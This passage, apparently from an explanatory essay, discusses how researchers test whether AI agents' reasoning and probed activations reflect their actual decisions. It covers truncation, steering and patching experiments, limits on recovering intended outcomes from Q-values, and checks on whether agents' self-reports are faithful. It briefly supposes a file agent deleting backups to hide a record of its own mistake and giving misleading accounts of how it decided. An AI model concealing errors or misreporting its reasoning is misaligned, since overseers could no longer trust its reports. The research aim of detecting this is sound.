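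Mendi and Bent also checked whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the usual format. The content of the reasoning still had a modest but reliable effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those the model made with all of it.

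### From a signal to a cause

Suppose a probe predicts from the file agent's early activations that the agent will delete the backups. The signal it reads might be part of the process that produces the deletion. It might instead represent only that the disk is nearly full, which leads the agent to delete the backups by some other path. Or it might reflect an early preference that the agent later drops, before deciding on the same action for different reasons. The probe could be equally accurate in all three cases.

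Steering helps test whether a signal causes the model's choice, because changing a cause should change its effect. But a steering vector can have effects that the model's normal activity doesn't. Cox and colleagues think theirs may represent a general idea, such as "implausible", rather than the answer to a particular question. Adding the vector at every token could then change how the model evaluates each step of its reasoning. A better test would change the signal only before the reasoning begins. Researchers could also change the signal while keeping the reasoning text fixed, to test whether the signal affects the choice without going through the text.

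It also matters which effect researchers measure, because activations that strongly affect the next candidate a model names may have almost no influence on its final answer. Han and colleagues took a model's activations from just before it named one candidate and used them to replace those from just before it named another. The model then named the first candidate 70 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent when they changed nothing. Han and colleagues treat this experiment as exploratory, and an earlier attempt of theirs to steer the model had failed its own checks.

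### What an agent's values leave out

A researcher who knows what an agent will do may still not know what outcome it is trying to bring about. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proved an early result about this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Many such agents learn a number $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards.

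Their proof uses an agent that can first go up or down. Whichever way it goes, it then has two options, one worth 2 and the other worth 1. The best total is the same by both routes:

$$Q(\text{start}, \text{up}) = Q(\text{start}, \text{down}) = 2$$

Someone who knows only that the agent expects a reward of 2 can't tell which route it expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that when several ways to act are equally good, no method applied after training can reliably recover an agent's intended outcome from its values alone.

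The proof applies only to values. An observer who also knew the agent's first move and where each action led could work out its route in this example. But that would show what was going to happen, which might differ from what the agent had learned to expect. Yau and colleagues therefore had their agents learn a "belief map" alongside the values. For each action, it stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there. Multiplying these expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results recovers $Q$.

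The map of a poorly trained blackjack agent showed that the agent overestimated the risk that another card would take it over 21, which explained why it stopped too early.

Many of these agents are model-free, which means they learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the actions will do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent may still behave intentionally, even though it can't make these predictions. The behavioural test by Ward and colleagues doesn't require them. Besides the agent that ignored the coin, they tested one that had learned to collect coins wherever they appeared. When the coin was right in front of it, this agent no longer ran to the end of the level, so by their definition it had intended to get the coin.

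A language model differs from these agents in many ways, but a probe that predicts its next action similarly doesn't show what the model is trying to achieve. For example, a probe could predict that the file agent will delete the backups without showing whether the agent is trying to free up space or to get rid of a record of its own mistake. Researchers would need a behavioural test like the one above to find out.

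### Early choices and later reports

Suppose the file agent decides to keep the backups before it writes anything, reasons for forty lines, and then says "I'm going to keep them." The report is true if the agent still intends to keep them when it speaks. It is also grounded if the agent would have said something else had it decided to delete them. Carruthers's view is that the real decision comes before the sentence in inner speech, and the report can be both true and grounded even if he is right.

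An early choice is a bigger problem for the agent's account of how it decided. "I weighed up both options and then chose to keep them" would be false, or at least misleading, if the weighing made no difference. "I'm keeping them because the policy says thirty days" could still be true, because the policy was in the prompt and may have influenced the choice before the agent wrote about it. To check, researchers would need to change the policy and see whether the early choice changed too, much as in the studies that planted hints.

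The opposite problem arises when an agent decides late. If it says at the start that it will keep the backups, but only works out what to do in the reasoning that follows, its statement may be a forecast or a guess rather than a report of a decision. In that case, the accurate answer would be that it hasn't decided yet.

Okcu and colleagues asked their model about the grid but not about its own decisions. To extend their method, researchers could stop at various points in the reasoning, ask one copy of the model whether it had decided on a move, and force another copy to move. They could give a third copy the sentence recommending a different move. If the model's answers were informative, that sentence should change the move less often at points where the answer was yes. For comparison, a second model should also judge from the same text whether the decision had been made.
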